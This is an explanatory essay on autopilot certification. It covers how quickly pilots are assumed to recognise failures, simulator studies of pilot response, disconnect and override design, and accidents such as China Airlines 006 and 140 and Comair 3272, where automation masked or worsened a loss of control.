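Together with the delays, the bank limits imply a maximum roll rate of 15 degrees per second. In cruise, an aeroplane that starts with its wings level can roll 60 degrees in 4 seconds. On final approach it can roll 30 degrees in 2 seconds. An aeroplane already in a 30-degree turn can roll another 30 degrees in 2 seconds. The real limit is somewhat lower, because the aeroplane keeps rolling for a moment after the pilot starts to correct.

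### The lowest height for using the autopilot

The height an aircraft loses in an autopilot failure determines how low the crew may leave the autopilot on. The manufacturer publishes either this minimum use height or the height loss itself in the flight manual.

For an approach with vertical guidance, engineers record how far the aeroplane drops below its intended path after the worst failure. They plot this deviation against a line that rises 1 foot for every 29 feet of distance from the runway. Under the ACJ and the 1968 circular, the line starts 15 feet above the runway threshold. The lowest acceptable height is the one at which the aeroplane's track just touches the line.

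For the airworthiness assessment, the FAA assumes an approach path that slopes at 3 degrees and crosses the threshold at 50 feet. At 2,000 feet from the threshold, this path is about 155 feet up and the line is about 84 feet up, so the aeroplane can lose 71 feet in a failure before it reaches the line. The margin is larger farther out, at about 107 feet when the aeroplane is 4,000 feet from the threshold.

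In the imagined failure, the aircraft would lose 64 feet after a 2-second delay, which would be just acceptable where the approach path is roughly 140 feet above the runway. After a 4-second delay it would lose 258 feet, which would be acceptable only where the path is at least roughly 700 feet up. Even with the same servo, the two extra seconds would therefore rule out the autopilot for most of the final descent.

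For approaches with no vertical guidance, the FAA uses a simpler calculation. If the autopilot has no built-in protection against failures, its minimum use height is typically 50 feet or twice the height loss, whichever is greater. A height loss of 20 feet gives a minimum of 50 feet, and a loss of 60 feet gives a minimum of 120 feet.

Regulators have disagreed about how alert a pilot is near the end of an approach. Under the main text of the ACJ, the test pilot could recover without delay once the aeroplane was below 80% of the decision altitude, the point at which the crew must climb away unless they can see the runway. The United Kingdom deleted that paragraph from its version.

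### Where the three seconds came from

Before 1968, the FAA accepted a 3-second delay that started when an accelerometer or other test instrument registered the aeroplane's response. In its 1968 circular, the FAA pointed out that pilots in normal service have no such instrument. They notice a failure when the aeroplane leaves its path, the controls move abnormally, or a warning goes off. The FAA therefore started the 3 seconds when the pilot recognised the failure. This gave the failure longer to develop, so the requirement on the autopilot became stricter.

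The FAA called the delays of 3 seconds and 1 second reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aeroplane and autopilot at all times, but it offered no measurements. In a 1983 law-journal article, Cooling and Herbers wrote that no available study supported either figure. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote that article but also report that the FAA's small-aeroplane staff suggested the figures came from a study of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in the 1960s. Even if that is right, airline pilots fly in pairs and train regularly for failures, while many light aeroplanes have one pilot, and US rules at the time did not require pilots to train on an autopilot before using it.

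The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes also allowed pilots 3 seconds to react after detecting a failure, and testers usually added 1 second for detecting an obvious one. Beringer and Harris, of the FAA's medical institute, tested whether ordinary pilots could respond within those 4 seconds.

### Two simulator studies

Beringer and Harris used a simulator that represented a Piper Malibu, a single-engined light aeroplane, with a common make of autopilot. The pilots had instrument ratings and experience with complex aircraft. They were told the study was about the routine use of autopilots. After half an hour of practice, each pilot flew a circuit between cloud layers, talked to air traffic control, looked out for other aircraft and kept the autopilot on as much as possible. Four failures occurred during the flight. In the first study, they were 13 to 15 minutes apart.

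The first study had 29 pilots aged 24 to 72, each with at least 300 hours of flying. In one failure, the autopilot rolled the aeroplane past its target bank at 6 degrees per second. In two others, false sensor signals made the aeroplane drift, either in roll at 1 degree per second or in pitch at 0.2 degrees per second. Some pilots disconnected the autopilot at once, while others left it on and first used the controls against it.

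| Failure in the first study | Average time to disconnect: at once | Average time to disconnect: after overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded roll, 6 degrees per second | 5.9 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Slow roll, 1 degree per second | 11.7 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Slow pitch, 0.2 degrees per second | 17.7 seconds | 46.2 seconds |

In the commanded roll, eighteen pilots disconnected the autopilot as their first response, and the slowest of them took 11.8 seconds. Another ten overrode it first. In the slow pitch failure, three pilots never worked out what was wrong and flew the aeroplane by hand with the autopilot still engaged.

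The times in the last column run until the pilot disconnected the autopilot, so they look more alarming than they are. A pilot who was holding the wheel against the servo may have had the bank under control long before then, and only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank in any recovery. But in a trim failure, a delay in disconnecting the autopilot can be fatal.

Beringer and Harris calculated that 9 seconds would have been enough for 90% of "this pilot sample" in the commanded roll. That figure can only refer to the pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once, because half of all 29 pilots took 8.5 seconds or more. For the whole group, 13 seconds would have been enough for only 69%.

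In the fourth failure, the pitch trim ran away in the nose-up direction. Pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to respond, and all but one took more than 3 seconds. Only three then took the best action, pressing and holding the disconnect button and pulling the trim's circuit breaker. Two never heard the warning tone, possibly because they had lost some of their high-frequency hearing.

The second study, with 24 pilots, used harsher failures. Some of the pilots had taken part nine months earlier, but they did no better or worse than the newcomers. A roll servo ran the ailerons to their stop and rolled the aeroplane at 12 to 15 degrees per second. The median first response came after 3.1 seconds, and 90% of the pilots had responded within 4.5 seconds. The average maximum bank was 38 degrees. The simple formula gives about the same result, since rolling at 12 degrees per second for 3.2 seconds,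 the average first response time, produces 38 degrees of bank. The match is partly luck, because a roll takes time to build up and to stop.

In another failure, the attitude indicator slowly drifted until it showed a bank of 25 to 30 degrees to the right when the aeroplane was level. The autopilot was working, but it followed the false reading and banked the aeroplane to the left. Pilots took 22 seconds on average to bring the wings level for the first time, and 49 seconds to identify the general problem. The average maximum bank was 48 degrees, 10 degrees more than in the hardover. The bank was steeper, although the failure was slower, because the pilots let it continue for longer. They could still see a faint horizon between the clouds, and would probably have taken even longer to react inside cloud.

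Pilots did worst when the pitch trim ran away in the nose-down direction. All 24 knew that they could overpower the autopilot's servos, but 13 failed to recover. The experimenters froze the simulator when the aeroplane was about to hit the ground or had gone too fast. The warning tone made no visible difference, since seven of the 13 had it and six did not.

These pilots were not especially slow to start, with a median time to first action of 6.1 seconds. But the usual first action, pressing the disconnect button, stopped the trim only while the pilot held the button down. Stopping it for good required pulling the circuit breaker, and the median time to do that was 16.1 seconds. In one recorded climb, the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon after 6.7 seconds. It reached 30 degrees below just before the experimenters stopped the run at more than 200 knots. Overpowering the pitch servo would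 not have removed the force of the mistrimmed tail.

### How far to trust these numbers

The simulator did not move. In a real aeroplane, a pilot can feel a sudden roll through the inner ear and the seat, and might respond sooner than these pilots did. Beringer and Harris acknowledged this limitation for the roll servo failure and planned further tests with motion or in flight. They argued that the lack of motion mattered much less for slow failures, which a pilot can barely feel.

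Other features of the experiment may have made the pilots faster. They had just read parts of the autopilot's manual and practised with it, and after the first failure they had reason to expect another. Pilots on routine flights may go years without one. These studies don't show how far the two effects cancel out.

The simulated autopilot was also more dangerous than the real model, which disconnects itself when the trim runs away. The experimenters removed that protection to represent autopilots that lack it. Thirteen failures out of 24 is therefore not an estimate of how often pilots using the real model would crash, and the proportion is imprecise because the group was small. The result is still strong evidence that knowing how to override a servo does not ensure recovery, particularly as half the group were instructors.

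In the first study, about half the pilots met the trim runaway on approach and half in a climb, and their average response times did not differ significantly. Beringer and Harris suggested that regulators consider using the same delay for both. However, with only a dozen or so pilots in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, and the FAA still uses the shorter delay of 1 second on approach.

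Some of the delay was deliberate. In interviews after the first study, nine pilots favoured disconnecting immediately, five preferred to fly through a malfunction while diagnosing it, and seven said their choice would depend on its severity. An owner who watches a fault for longer can describe it better to the mechanic and may save on the repair bill. Pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure tended to respond faster. Yet in the slow roll failure, pilots who overrode the autopilot before disconnecting it reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected at once. More training does not necessarily lead to a quicker disconnect if it has not covered this kind of failure.

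Beringer and Harris thought the 3-second delay in the existing guidelines was adequate for failures that produce strong accelerations and need only a simple response. For subtler failures, they recommended a longer delay in certification tests, along with regular training and more autopilots that detect their own faults and disconnect.

### What a longer delay would require

If regulators adopted a longer time for the pilot to notice and react, manufacturers would have to make the worst roll the autopilot can cause slower, because the highest roll rate that keeps the aeroplane within 60 degrees is the available bank divided by that time.

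| Time before correction | Starting with wings level | Starting in a 30-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 degrees per second | 15 degrees per second |
| 4 seconds | 15 degrees per second | 7.5 degrees per second |
| 5 seconds | 12 degrees per second | 6 degrees per second |
| 9 seconds | 6.7 degrees per second | 3.3 degrees per second |

A runaway roll servo at 15 degrees per second, which Beringer and Harris considered possible in this class of aeroplane, would roll it through the allowed 60 degrees in 4 seconds. Almost 80% of their pilots had disconnected the servo within 5 seconds. A 5-second standard would cut the allowable rate to 12 degrees per second, and a 9-second standard would cut it to 6.7.

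According to Beringer and Harris, an autopilot usually rolls into a turn at 5 degrees per second. A limit of 6.7 degrees per second would therefore allow ordinary turns from level flight but leave little margin for turbulence. A limit of 3.3 degrees per second would interfere with normal flying, as a clutch that slips too easily does.

The other way to reduce the excursion is to shorten the time the fault lasts. A monitor that disconnects a faulty servo after 1 second would limit a roll of 15 degrees per second to about 15 degrees, however slowly the pilot reacted. But this works only for faults that the monitor can detect. If the autopilot is working correctly but receives a false attitude signal, the monitor would have to compare the signal with a second source to detect the error.

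### After the 737 MAX

The pilot's response time became a public issue after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused MCAS, a software function that adjusts the tailplane, to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS is not an autopilot and worked only when the autopilot was off, but its safety assessment relied on similar assumptions about the pilot.

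According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement of the tailplane and immediately trim against it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tailplane alone. In the accidents, the false reading that triggered the tailplane movement also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the first automatic movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about 3 seconds after it ended, or 12 seconds after it began. He may have been pulling on the column before then. The crew applied the full remedy, switching off the electric trim, later still.

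The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on the two accident flights, and on an earlier flight with the same fault, did not match Boeing's assumptions. In its recommendations to the FAA, it called for more robust methods of validating such assumptions. The crews had to identify one problem from several alerts, whereas a pilot in an autopilot malfunction test usually has one failure to recognise.

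The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR, 2019), a review by several countries' aviation authorities, also examined the aircraft's certification. It questioned whether training prepares pilots for failures they have never encountered. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations*, a report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023), JATR found no study that substantiated the FAA's recognition and reaction times. JATR also found that manufacturers seemed to treat guidance for test flights as a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction.

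JATR cited Beringer and Harris and two later FAA studies in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A 2013 NASA study by Casner, Geven and Williams tested active airline pilots and also found response times substantially longer than the FAA's, even for events the pilots expected. This suggests that the 3-second figure is too short for professional pilots as well as amateurs.

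The US Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires applicants for new or amended approvals of large passenger and cargo aeroplanes to use realistic pilot response times, supported by test data or analysis and by the scientific consensus. The Act does not specify a time, and the requirement begins only once the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review. In a February presentation, the FAA (2021) listed a literature review on pilots' response times to alerts among the projects it was starting.

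The autopilot circular still includes the 3 seconds, and GAMA does not propose a different number. It accepts that a standard time may remain in use, but wants manufacturers to validate it for each failure with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise. It recommends that industry develop the validation method, which would let the companies whose designs depend on this time decide how to measure it.

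## Switching the autopilot off

Once a pilot has recognised a failure, the quickest remedy is usually to switch the autopilot off, which takes one press of a button on a large aeroplane. How well this works depends on the state of the aeroplane at that moment, and in two accidents the aeroplane was already rolling out of control.

### The button on the control wheel

The eCFR rule for large aeroplanes requires a quick disengagement control on each control wheel or its equivalent. Under the FAA's circular, each pilot must be able to press it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers. The pilot should be able to find it without looking, reach it with a finger or thumb from the normal grip, and press it without moving the wheel.

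An autopilot disconnect button that is easy to reach in cruise can be awkward to reach in an upset, when the wheel may be far to one side or the pilot may be pulling on it hard. The FAA asks designers to allow for this, and for the possibility that the pilot will need the other hand to press the button.

Pilots can easily press the autopilot disengage button by mistake. The FAA advises designers to keep it from interfering with nearby switches, such as those for the radio and trim. For controls in general, the agency suggests using shape and stiffness as well as position to prevent accidental use. Pilots who changed aircraft types have confused the button that disengages automatic thrust with the one that commands take-off or go-around thrust, because manufacturers put them in different places.

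SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025), guidance from an online aviation safety library, lists an accidental press among the causes of unintended disconnections, along with sensor failures and jammed control surfaces. Such a disconnection should not be an emergency in itself. Pilots should be ready to fly by hand at any time, and airlines may dispatch many aircraft with the autopilot out of service. But without an autopilot, the crew must get clearance to descend below 29,000 feet, out of the airspace where aircraft are only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and normally may not fly the approaches meant for the poorest visibility.

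### When the button does not work

The rule requires a safety assessment for a failed disengage command, which should cover approaches, when there is little time to try anything else. If the assessment shows that the aeroplane needs a second way to disengage the autopilot, the FAA advises checking that this backup is independent of the button, easy for each pilot to reach, and reliable.

Independence matters because a shared part can disable both methods at once. Suppose the button and a switch on the panel each fail once in 10,000 attempts. If they share no parts, both fail on the same attempt about once in 100 million. If both work through one relay that sticks once in 50,000 attempts, the pilot loses both about that often, no matter how reliable the switches are.

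The Beech Baron that crashed at Fayetteville had this kind of weakness, because every switch that cut the power relied on the same sticking electromagnet to release the pitch servo.

A backup can also fail unnoticed because crews rarely use it. If a switch breaks on average once in 100,000 flying hours and crews test it every 10 hours, the chance that it is already broken when a pilot needs it is about 1 in 20,000. If mechanics test it only every 2,000 hours, the chance is about 1 in 100.

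The FAA accepts three backups: turning off the switch that engages the autopilot, using the disengage bar on the mode panel, and operating the trim switch on the control wheel. It does not accept circuit breakers. The circular gives no reason, but one may be that pilots can take a long time to find and pull a breaker, as they did in Beringer and Harris's simulated trim runaway.

If a manufacturer instead concludes that a pilot could land by hand with the autopilot still engaged, the FAA expects a demonstration in flight.

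### Warnings and transients

When the autopilot disengages, a pilot has to take over at once. The rule therefore requires a visual and an audible warning for each pilot, distinct from every other cockpit warning. Loss of automatic thrust requires only a caution, a less urgent alert. Under the FAA's circular, the autopilot warning should last long enough for both pilots to recognise it without making it hard for them to talk. It continues until a pilot presses the disengagement button, re-engages the autopilot or silences the warning another approved way.

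SKYbrary cites Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 that crashed near Miami in December 1972, as an example of the danger of an unnoticed disconnection. By its account, the aeroplane began to descend because the autopilot had disengaged, and the crew did not notice.

The rule also limits the transient that follows disengagement. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins. A significant one may, but recovering from it must not expose the occupants to accelerations or attitudes that could cause further harm. Which limit applies depends on the conditions:

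| Conditions | Examples in the FAA circular | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Light or moderate turbulence, most icing | Minor |
| Rare normal | Severe turbulence, windshear, ice from large drops, uneven ice | Significant |
| Non-normal | Failed engine, large fuel imbalance, loss of a hydraulic system | Significant |

The FAA says the autopilot's command approaches its maximum authority when the aircraft has uneven ice, a fuel imbalance or a failed engine. The rule therefore allows the larger disturbance in the conditions where the autopilot is likely to be applying the most force when it disconnects.

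### "Bark before bite"

An autopilot can hide other imbalances just as it hides a failed trim. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot applies a little more aileron, and the aeroplane stays level and on course. The instruments that pilots normally watch show nothing unusual. Only the position of the controls shows the growing aileron correction, until the autopilot reaches its limit and the aeroplane starts to deviate.

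According to the FAA, this has happened in service with autopilots that were working normally, and some of the aircraft went out of control after disengagement. The FAA's "bark before bite" advice is to alert the crew whenever flying by hand after disengagement could demand exceptional skill or alertness. The alert should normally be a caution or a warning.

Designers can monitor several signs of trouble. A sustained roll command suggests uneven ice, fuel or thrust. A sustained pitch command suggests that the automatic trim has stopped working. A bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's limits suggests that something has overcome it.

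The alert should give the pilots time to take hold of the controls and disengage the autopilot themselves. The FAA prefers an autopilot that stays engaged when the aeroplane is out of trim. If the autopilot disengages automatically, the alert has to come well before it does. Designers also have to choose an alert threshold that does not cause frequent false alarms. The advice exempts functions that put the aeroplane out of trim on purpose, such as the nose-up trim that some systems add before landing.

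Manufacturers test the autopilot in natural ice or with artificial ice shapes attached to the aeroplane. If the autopilot needs large inputs to compensate for the ice, the test team checks whether the crew gets an adequate indication and how the aeroplane responds when the autopilot disengages.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. The autopilot was holding height and course, and a linked system controlled the thrust. In light turbulence about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, the linked system reduced thrust. When it increased thrust again at 10:11:10, the outer engine on the right wing did not respond. About a minute and a half later, that engine flamed out (its fuel stopped burning).

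The remaining engines pushed the nose to the right, which also rolled the aeroplane right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot controlled roll only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could turn the control wheel about 23 degrees, whereas the captain later turned it to 59 degrees when flying by hand.

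The autopilot had to hold the left wing slightly down, which made the aeroplane slip sideways and added drag. The aeroplane slowed, and the ailerons became less effective. Aerodynamic forces vary roughly with the square of the speed, so as the speed fell from 251 to 225 knots, the same aileron angle lost about a fifth of its effect. The flight recorder shows how the autopilot ran out of authority:

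| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level | Right outer engine fails to respond |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | Autopilot compensates |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left | Engine has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | Autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level | Aeroplane is rolling slowly right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | Aeroplane is descending |
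| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | Captain disengages the autopilot |

The captain was watching the airspeed. He first used the autopilot's controls to lower the nose, then disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster, rather than in response to the roll. The NTSB concluded that he did not know how far the aeroplane had banked.

The wheel returned to the centre within three or four seconds. At 10:15:00 it was 59 degrees to the right, which made the roll worse, and seven seconds later it was 57 degrees to the left. The aeroplane rolled almost a full circle with its nose as much as 69 degrees down, and lost 10,310 feet in the first 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aeroplane came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people suffered serious injuries, and large parts of the tailplane broke off.

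The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, and wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That seems fair for the first three minutes, when the heading changed by only about 4 degrees and the wings stayed nearly level. The main sign was therefore the turned wheel, which the captain was not holding. But after 10:13:58, the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, clearly showed the roll.

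The roll from wings level to 64 degrees took 52 seconds, an average of about 1.2 degrees per second. That is close to the slow roll in Beringer and Harris's study, but here nothing in the autopilot had failed. A certification test that only simulates autopilot failures would not have revealed the problem.

Boeing's training manual told pilots how to avoid it. After an engine failure with the autopilot on, the pilot should add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred. The pilot should disengage the autopilot only after doing this, with a firm hold on the controls. The rudder trim is then countering most of the uneven thrust, so disengaging releases very little force. The recorder showed no rudder pedal input before the captain lost control.

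### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop airliner, crashed while approaching Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain*, the aircraft left the Cincinnati area at about 15:08 and crashed at about 15:54.

The aeroplane had levelled off at 4,000 feet when controllers asked the crew to turn left. According to the NTSB's early account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*, the autopilot banked the aeroplane about 20 degrees to the left, then turned the control wheel to the right to stop the roll at that angle. But the aeroplane had ice on its wings and was flying slowly with its flaps retracted. The crew lost control after the autopilot disconnected automatically, according to the FAA's *Embraer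 EMB-120RT*. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Thin, Rough Ice Accumulation Causes Twin-turboprop Aircraft Upset* (1999) reports that the aeroplane rolled until nearly upside down.

The NTSB's *Comair Findings* concludes that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt that they needed more and more force to the right to hold the left turn. They could then have increased speed or taken other action before losing control. The Comair autopilot disengaged according to its own logic, whereas the China Airlines captain chose when to disengage his, although he did so late.

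The NTSB blamed the crash on inadequate certification standards and procedures for icing, including the FAA's failure to require adequate minimum airspeeds. The autopilot was not the main cause, and flying faster would have given the aeroplane more margin whether or not the autopilot was on.

A Comair crew lost control of another EMB-120 in March 2001. According to the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, Flight 5054 slowed in icing while the autopilot trimmed the elevator to hold height. The crew disconnected the autopilot only after the aeroplane had gone out of control, and then found the control wheel extremely difficult to handle.

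AIN's *Icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009) adds a detail about what appears to be the same event, in which the pilots recovered at 10,000 feet. Comair's EMB-120 pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel the autopilot trimming the nose up as the aeroplane lost speed in ice. In this incident the wheel would have turned 1.3 times. The habit served as a warning that the autopilot did not provide, but it did not prevent this upset.

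### Is an off switch enough?

Switching the autopilot off works well when the autopilot is causing the problem. If a servo has run away, disconnecting it leaves an aeroplane that flies normally, provided the trim has not run away too. On the China Airlines and Comair flights, though, the autopilot was counteracting the problem. Once it was off, the pilots had an unbalanced aeroplane that was already rolling, and only seconds to work out why.

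One reply is that the switch was adequate and the crews needed to use it earlier. The NTSB thought the China Airlines captain would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had disengaged the autopilot as soon as the engine failed to respond. It reached the same conclusion about the Comair crew. Both are expert judgements about what the pilots would have felt, not test results, but they are plausible because a pilot cannot turn the wheel 20 degrees by hand without noticing.

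To disengage early, a pilot needs a reason to, and a good alert could supply one. The China Airlines recording allows a rough estimate of how much time different alerts would have gained:

- An alert for a sustained roll command, set at 20 degrees of wheel, would have sounded about 100 seconds before the captain disengaged the autopilot.
- An alert that waited until the autopilot reached its limit would have given 67 seconds.
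- A bank alert set at 30 degrees would have given less than 17 seconds.
- A low-speed alert might not have sounded in time. The aeroplane was still flying at 221 knots, and its stall speed at that weight was about 155.

Even the shortest of these warnings is longer than the 4 seconds that certification tests assume for a hardover in cruise. But the captain had to act on the warning, and he had already missed other information. The first officer had told him the speed was falling, and told him about the bank at around the time he disengaged the autopilot. In Beringer and Harris's trim runaway, a warning tone made no visible difference to how many pilots recovered. The FAA says awareness and action can prevent a loss of control, but it cites service experience and gives no measurements.

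The evidence on training is mixed. The captain had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training, and still did not apply the rudder. But the same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude. The NTSB took this as proof that a crew had enough time to respond properly. The logbook entries it quotes do not mention the autopilot, so we can't tell whether those crews faced the same autopilot problem and handled it, or never faced it.

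China Airlines did not teach recovery from unusual attitudes in its simulator, and the NTSB found that the major US airlines' courses were similar. The checklists for engine trouble gave the first officer no tasks. SKYbrary now recommends that one pilot focus solely on flying the aircraft and watching the automation, which might have freed the captain from the engine problem. The NTSB urged the FAA to complete a training programme on using the whole crew in this way.

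Another approach is to give the pilot control before the imbalance builds up. The NTSB concluded after the Comair crash that pilots need to disengage the autopilot in all icing conditions. After the later EMB-120 upset, the manufacturer recommended a cockpit placard telling pilots to do so, and the FAA made the placard mandatory. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the FAA required the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small twin turboprop, to have a device that disconnects the autopilot before the aeroplane stalls. The pilot then takes over before the autopilot has trimmed the aeroplane fully nose-up.

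The FAA's circular for large aeroplanes is less strict than the NTSB and says the autopilot need not always be off in such conditions, because it may help the crew significantly. A rule to disengage in ice also works only if the crew know there is ice, and the circular warns that pilots flying on autopilot may not notice it building up.

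## Pushing against an engaged autopilot

A pilot who has to act quickly may move the controls without pressing the disconnect button. This is an override, because the autopilot is still engaged. In Beringer and Harris's first simulator study, about a third of the pilots began by opposing the autopilot by hand when it rolled the aircraft too far.

The FAA's definition of an override sets no minimum force, so it covers both a hard pull to avoid another aircraft and a light push that lasts half a minute. The FAA notes that pilots sometimes push lightly to "assist" the autopilot in a manoeuvre, or lean on the controls by accident. With automatic trim, a light push can be more dangerous than a hard one.

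### Three ways an autopilot can respond

Many autopilots give way when the pilot pushes against them, but stay engaged. On a light aeroplane, the servo's clutch slips while the pilot pushes and grips again when the pilot lets go. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) describes a similar mechanism on the Airbus A300-600, a twin-engined airliner. A force above a threshold mechanically disconnects the autopilot's actuator from the control surface, and the actuator reconnects when the pilot releases the force.

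Other autopilots switch themselves off when a pilot pushes hard enough. The pilot then has sole control, and the usual disengagement warning sounds.

An autopilot can also do neither, in which case the servo holds the control until someone uses the switch. The old small-aeroplane rule permitted this if the manufacturer relied on the switch. The current large-aeroplane rule does not mention such a design, but a manufacturer would struggle to show no potential hazard if the pilot cannot move the elevator during a collision warning.

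For autopilots that switch themselves off, the FAA advises that they do so under a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower them. A pilot who bumps the column while climbing into the seat should not disengage the autopilot. The 25 lb level used on some aircraft types applies outside the approach. The FAA has accepted higher forces for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds, to reduce unwanted disengagements. (In a go-around, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.)

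The autopilot may disengage at a different force from the one that moves the elevator. For example, if the elevator moves at 15 lb and the autopilot disengages at 25 lb, a pilot who pushes with 20 lb moves the elevator while the autopilot and its automatic trim are still on.

### How the trim turns an override into a trap

Imagine that the autopilot is holding height and the pilot pushes the column forward to descend.

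1. The elevator moves, the nose drops and the aeroplane starts to descend.
2. The autopilot measures the loss of height and commands the nose up. Its servo pushes back, but the pilot is stronger.
3. The nose-up command persists because the aeroplane does not return to its height. The automatic trim responds as it would to a shift in the aeroplane's balance, by slowly moving the trim tab or tailplane nose-up.
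4. The nose begins to rise again, so the pilot pushes harder. The trim keeps running.
5. The pilot lets go or disengages the autopilot. The trim stays where it is, and the nose pitches up.

Suppose a pilot must push with 10 lb to overcome the servo, and the trim adds 2 lb for every second the override lasts. After 15 seconds, the pilot is pushing with 40 lb. Disengaging the autopilot removes the servo's 10 lb but leaves the 30 lb from the trim, which is three times what section 25.143 allows a pilot to hold for long in pitch.

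On light aeroplanes, the trim commonly responds to the load on the pitch servo, but on the A300-600 it follows the autopilot's elevator commands. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004) explains that the autopilot deflects the elevator to correct the height, and the trim system then adjusts the tailplane after a short delay. If a pilot overrides the autopilot, the pilot controls the elevator while the tailplane continues to follow the autopilot.

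### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300-600 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya at night. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. It sits below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot operates it by moving the fingers in the same direction as when reducing thrust. The engines sped up, and the flight director changed to go-around mode.

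The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, because they still intended to land. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine which one. It thought they may have hoped to select landing mode and let the autopilots regain the glide path. But go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots acted to raise the nose while the first officer was pushing it down.

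| Local time | Pressure altitude | Tailplane, nose-up | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 feet | 5.3° | First officer triggers the go-around lever |
| 20:14:18 | About 1,040 feet | 5.3° | Both autopilots engage |
| 20:14:37 | 880 feet | 12.3° | Tailplane reaches its limit |
| 20:14:49 | 700 feet | 12.3° | First officer disengages the autopilots |
| 20:14:57 | 570 feet | 12.3° | Stall protection increases thrust |
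| 20:15:11 | 600 feet | 12.3° | Captain starts a go-around |
| About 20:15:31 | 1,730 feet | 7.4° | Aeroplane has stalled and begins to fall |

Starting at 20:14:20, the tailplane moved 7 degrees in 17 seconds. Over roughly the same period, the first officer's push increased the elevators' nose-down angle from 3.5 to 8.5 degrees. The tailplane with its elevators has about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of tailplane movement has much more effect than a degree of elevator movement. At first the push outweighed the tailplane's effect, and the aeroplane began to descend. From 20:14:30, the tailplane's effect was greater and the nose rose.

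The first officer appears to have pressed the trim switch on his control wheel three times, probably to relieve the force, but it had no effect. According to an FAA bulletin, the switch disengages the A300's autopilot in most modes, but in land or go-around mode it neither disengages the autopilot nor moves the tailplane.

The crew also failed to leave go-around mode, which required selecting both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode. The Commission thought they had probably pressed only the landing-mode button, which could not cancel go-around mode directly. The captain twice pointed out that the mode was still on and told the first officer to push the nose down. The captain was not holding the controls, and the first officer did not tell him how heavy they had become.

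After 31 seconds, the first officer disengaged the autopilots. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The aeroplane was slowing with its nose high, which triggered a stall-protection function that commands full thrust. The extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aeroplane climbed. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* records his surprise at the force on the controls.

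He reduced the thrust, then increased it again to go around. The nose reached 52.6 degrees above the horizon before the aeroplane fell. At 20:15:45 it hit the ground, 56 seconds after the autopilots disengaged. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

Recovery may still have been possible when the first officer disengaged the autopilots. Later in the flight, the tailplane moved 3.5 degrees nose-down in 6 seconds. At that rate, the crew could have removed all 7 degrees of nose-up trim in about 12 seconds. But the captain used the trim switch only in short bursts, and the Commission inferred that he did not know how the tailplane was set.

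### Why the crew did not see the trim moving

The A300-600 had two trim indicators and two striped trim wheels, all on the centre pedestal, where neither pilot was necessarily looking. The cockpit was dark. A sound called the "whooler" played during continuous electric trimming in manual flight, but not when the autopilot was trimming.

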